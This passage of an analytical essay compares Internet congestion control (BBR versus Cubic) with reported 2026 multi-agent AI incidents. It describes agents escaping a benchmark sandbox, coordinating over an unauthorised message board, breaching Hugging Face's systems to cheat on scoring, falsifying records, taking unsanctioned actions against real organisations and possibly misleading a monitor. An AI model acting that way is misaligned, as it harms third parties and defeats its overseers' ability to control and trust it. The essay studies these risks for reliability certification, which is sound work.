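If everyone did the same, the network could again waste much of its capacity. In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (1999), Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall explain that this can happen even if no sender transmits unnecessary copies. For example, a packet that crosses five links before a router discards it has used capacity on all five without being delivered.

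Whether selfish senders would cause a collapse depends on the rest of the system. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Aditya Akella and colleagues analysed this as a game in which each sender adjusts its response to congestion to get the most capacity. The outcome was reasonably efficient with an older method of recovering lost packets, because aggressive senders lost many packets at once and recovered slowly. Newer methods made recovery quicker, which reduced the penalty that had kept senders in check and made the outcome very inefficient.

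### BBR and a stable mixture

Google introduced a different rule, called BBR, which Jacobson helped design, in 2016. A BBR sender sets its speed using estimates of how fast the slowest link on its route can deliver packets and how long a round trip takes when the queues are empty. The original version mostly ignored packet loss, partly because a poor connection can lose packets even without congestion.

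BBR limits its speed, but it doesn't follow the rule that older programs rely on others to follow. The most common of these older programs is Cubic, the default in the Linux operating system, which cuts its limit by about 30% after a loss.

Ranysha Ware and colleagues found in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019) that a single BBR sender could take about 40% of a link's capacity even when it competed with 16 senders that used an older rule. An equal share would be about 6%, but the other 16 senders averaged less than 4% each.

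BBR's share of the bandwidth depends on its cap on data in transit, which is about twice what it estimates the route can hold. Cubic slows down after each packet loss, while BBR keeps sending up to its cap, so adding more Cubic senders doesn't reduce BBR's share much.

This advantage gives companies a reason to switch to BBR. In *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?* (2022), Ayush Mishra, Wan Hong Tiu and Ben Leong estimated that BBR probably already carried more than 40% of the data that users download. But their model predicts that BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it, because BBR senders increasingly compete with one another. If senders care mainly about speed, the Internet should settle on a stable mixture of BBR and Cubic in which nobody gains by switching.

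A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose 17 senders share a link, and those using BBR always take a combined 40% of it.

| Senders that use BBR | Share for each BBR sender | Share for each Cubic sender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 10% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 8.6% |

With seven BBR senders, no sender gains by switching. A Cubic sender's share would fall from 6.0% to 5.0% if it changed to BBR, and a BBR sender's share would fall from 5.7% to 5.5% if it changed to Cubic. In a real network, the balance depends on conditions such as queue length, and the group's share isn't exactly constant.

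BBR can enter a population that uses Cubic, but it can't take over, because Cubic does better once BBR is common. The two therefore coexist, unlike cases in which a rule either resists rare rule breakers or disappears. In the example, the final shares are also almost equal because senders no longer gain by switching. Chiu and Jain's proof doesn't explain this result, since it no longer applies when the two are mixed.

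A stable mixture can still be inefficient. Mario Hock, Roland Bless and Martina Zitterbart found in *Experimental Evaluation of BBR Congestion Control* (2017) that several BBR senders sharing a link could overload it and cause heavy packet losses where routers had room for only short queues. Google later revised BBR to respond to packet loss as well.

### Who gains, who notices and who can correct it

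The three systems face different kinds of deviation, which call for different remedies.

| System | Who gains from a deviation | Who can see it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | A driver who cuts in saves a little time | Nearby drivers and cameras | Police, one driver at a time; a company or regulator, for a whole fleet |
| Air traffic | Nobody | The other aircraft's TCAS, within seconds | Regulators, airlines and equipment manufacturers |
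| Internet | A sender gets more capacity | Others notice losses but often can't identify the cause | Companies that run large senders, and operators of routers |

Air traffic has the easiest incentive problem, because both crews want to avoid a collision. Once both know which instruction has priority, neither gains by following a different one. But it was hard to get every airline to adopt the same rule and every aircraft to carry equipment that could cope with a mistake.

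On roads, a regulator can act faster against a fleet than against millions of drivers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. The regulator said earlier corrective measures hadn't stopped the cars from entering such zones. Within ten days, Waymo had stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued a software recall, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

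In these incidents, the driverless cars broke the rules. Waymo's published safety comparison doesn't cover the incidents because it leaves out freeways. The recall also covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan points out that drivers often handle such situations through social cues. Most people who see a police car weaving across the lanes ahead will slow down, even if they have never learned what the manoeuvre means. A proof that assumes every car obeys the traffic code wouldn't cover such behaviour unless its designers had included these customs in the model.

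No regulator approves the rules that Internet senders use, and a user whose connection slows down can't easily tell which sender is responsible. But a few companies control much of the traffic, so a software update from one of them can change how a large part of the Internet behaves.

Routers can also remove the reward for breaking the rule. In fair queuing, a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. A connection that sends too much fills its own queue and loses its own packets, while the others keep their share. The protection then depends on the router instead of the other senders. However, a sender can still get more by opening many connections. Akella and colleagues found that a simpler method that doesn't require the router to track every connection could also restore an efficient outcome among selfish senders.

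## Incident reports: many agents breaking rules together

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi, who mostly decide to do so separately, the agents helped one another break the same rules within a few days.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents breaking the rules of a test together. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concluded that they were looking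 for ways to cheat on the test. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

### How many agents took part

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had the records of about 1,300 agents. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

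The share of rule breakers depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined. The share was below the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement among all agents, but far above it among those in contact with one another.

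### Did the agents lead one another astray?

Wijk and colleagues examined why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored, or reach the scoring system | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Another agent had assigned it a task | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

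A language model sorted the reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely.

Some records show agents directly influencing each other. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One hesitated because it still had a large computing budget, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead.

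Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the group whether it should email a stranger for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to join the attack, but none that tried to alert a human.

The agents may have behaved alike mainly because they faced the same problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Messages from other agents may only have helped them justify what they were already doing. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative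 AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but two days later an agent set up the main one, without knowing that other agents had started a separate board a few hours before. Agents can therefore break the same rule without copying each other, though these agents may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and that the research model had trained while earlier agents were using a message board.

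Researchers could separate these causes by giving two sets of agents the same tasks and letting only one set read the messages. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this experiment because they had no access to the research model. The cause affects which remedy would work, since blocking messages would do little if impossible tasks alone started the same behaviour in every agent.

### Coordination across separate test runs

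The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case in the same month, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected malicious code that one agent had submitted.

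One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Agents in other runs found and used these. The 10 runs are therefore not independent evidence of how often a model misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity and a few connected events.

A shared fault in the test may also have contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

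### Why this wasn't an invasion

In the Hugging Face attack, participation among agents on the board rose within hours from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that a way into the company's systems worked. The agents that joined were already running and changed their behaviour before anyone knew whether the attack would bring any benefit. Rule-breaking therefore spread without the selection that spreads it in evolutionary models.

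Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, which meant breaking the shared rule. Under replicator dynamics, such agents would become rarer, at least if they met partners at random.

The probability that a large share of the population will start breaking the rule at once depends on what the agents have in common. The invasion barrier doesn't measure this probability.

### The same record, a different risk

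Suppose 100 agents each break a rule on 1% of tasks, and the system tolerates 33 rule breakers. If the violations are independent, the chance that 34 or more agents break the rule on the same task is about 3 in 10⁴².

Now suppose that one kind of task, which makes up 1% of the total, causes every agent to break the rule. The system then exceeds its limit on 1% of tasks. Each agent still breaks the rule on 1% of tasks, so a company that tested the agents separately couldn't tell the two cases apart.

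The company can still calculate a worst case without knowing how the violations overlap. On average, one agent breaks the rule per task. If 34 or more agents broke it on more than one task in 34, the average would be higher than one. The system therefore exceeds its limit on at most one task in 34, or about 2.9%. To guarantee a figure below 0.1% in this way, the company would need each agent to break the rule on less than 0.034% of tasks.

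### Certification without assuming independence

Measuring how agents fail together can give a better guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not significantly reduce it further.

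The certificate starts from measured rates, such as how often each agent complies and how often agents comply together. A computer considers every possible pattern of compliance and violation, then searches for the pattern probabilities that fit the measurements but make the group as unreliable as possible. The certificate guarantees the reliability in that worst case, after an allowance for sampling error.

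Suppose three agents each break a rule on 10% of tasks. These rates alone guarantee only that all three comply on at least 70% of tasks. If tests show that each pair breaks the rule together on 9% of tasks, the guaranteed minimum rises to 88%, before allowing for sampling error.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests of a four-stage system, measuring 14 quantities instead of 10 raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. That is still low, but individual compliance rates alone provide no guarantee when four agents average below 75% reliability.

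A common alternative is to fit a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can become more misleading as data accumulate. If the model is wrong, more data make its estimate more precise but not correct, and the claimed minimum reliability can end up above the true reliability.

The full calculation for their own certificate is also practical only for small groups, because the number of possible patterns of compliance and violation grows from 16 with four agents to more than 10³⁰ with 100. A test that includes only solvable tasks would also reveal little about how agents behave together when their tasks are impossible.

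### Would different models help?

Using several models can prevent one trigger from affecting every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, lists this as a possible control because copies of one model tend to share blind spots.

The number of agents that break the rule together depends on how many models they run on. In the table, 100 agents are divided equally among different models. Each model has its own trigger, which occurs independently on 1% of tasks and makes every copy of that model break the rule.

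| Models | Copies of each | Tasks on which more than 33 agents break the rule | Tasks on which all 100 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.06% | 96% |
| 100 | 1 | practically none | 37% |

Using two models instead of one doubles the risk, because either model has enough copies to exceed the limit alone. With four models, the system exceeds the limit only when at least two triggers occur on the same task.

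Diverse models help a system that tolerates some rule breakers, but the last column shows that they can hurt one that tolerates none. A proof that requires every agent to comply applies on 99% of tasks when all the agents share one trigger, but on only 37% when their violations are independent.

Different models can also respond to the same trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the research model, and both Sol and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. If one trigger affected all four models in the table, the system would again exceed its limit on 1% of tasks.

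The same problem affects the systems that monitor agents. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to review that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the records while testing ways to fool the scoring system.

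### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) describes the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, the company had notified dozens of outside parties about misaligned activity by its models and was still reviewing past records. Not all of these notices concern groups of agents, and we can't calculate a rate from the number of affected parties without knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed.

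Companies can also miss incidents or fail to recognise their importance. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June about agents using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked.

The known cases may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because both organisations had switched off safeguards. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

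Lowering each agent's violation rate doesn't make violations independent. If safeguards reduced the rate in the example from 1% to 0.01% but every agent still had the same trigger, all 100 would break the rule together on one task in 10,000. A system that handled 10,000 tasks a day would exceed its limit about once a day.
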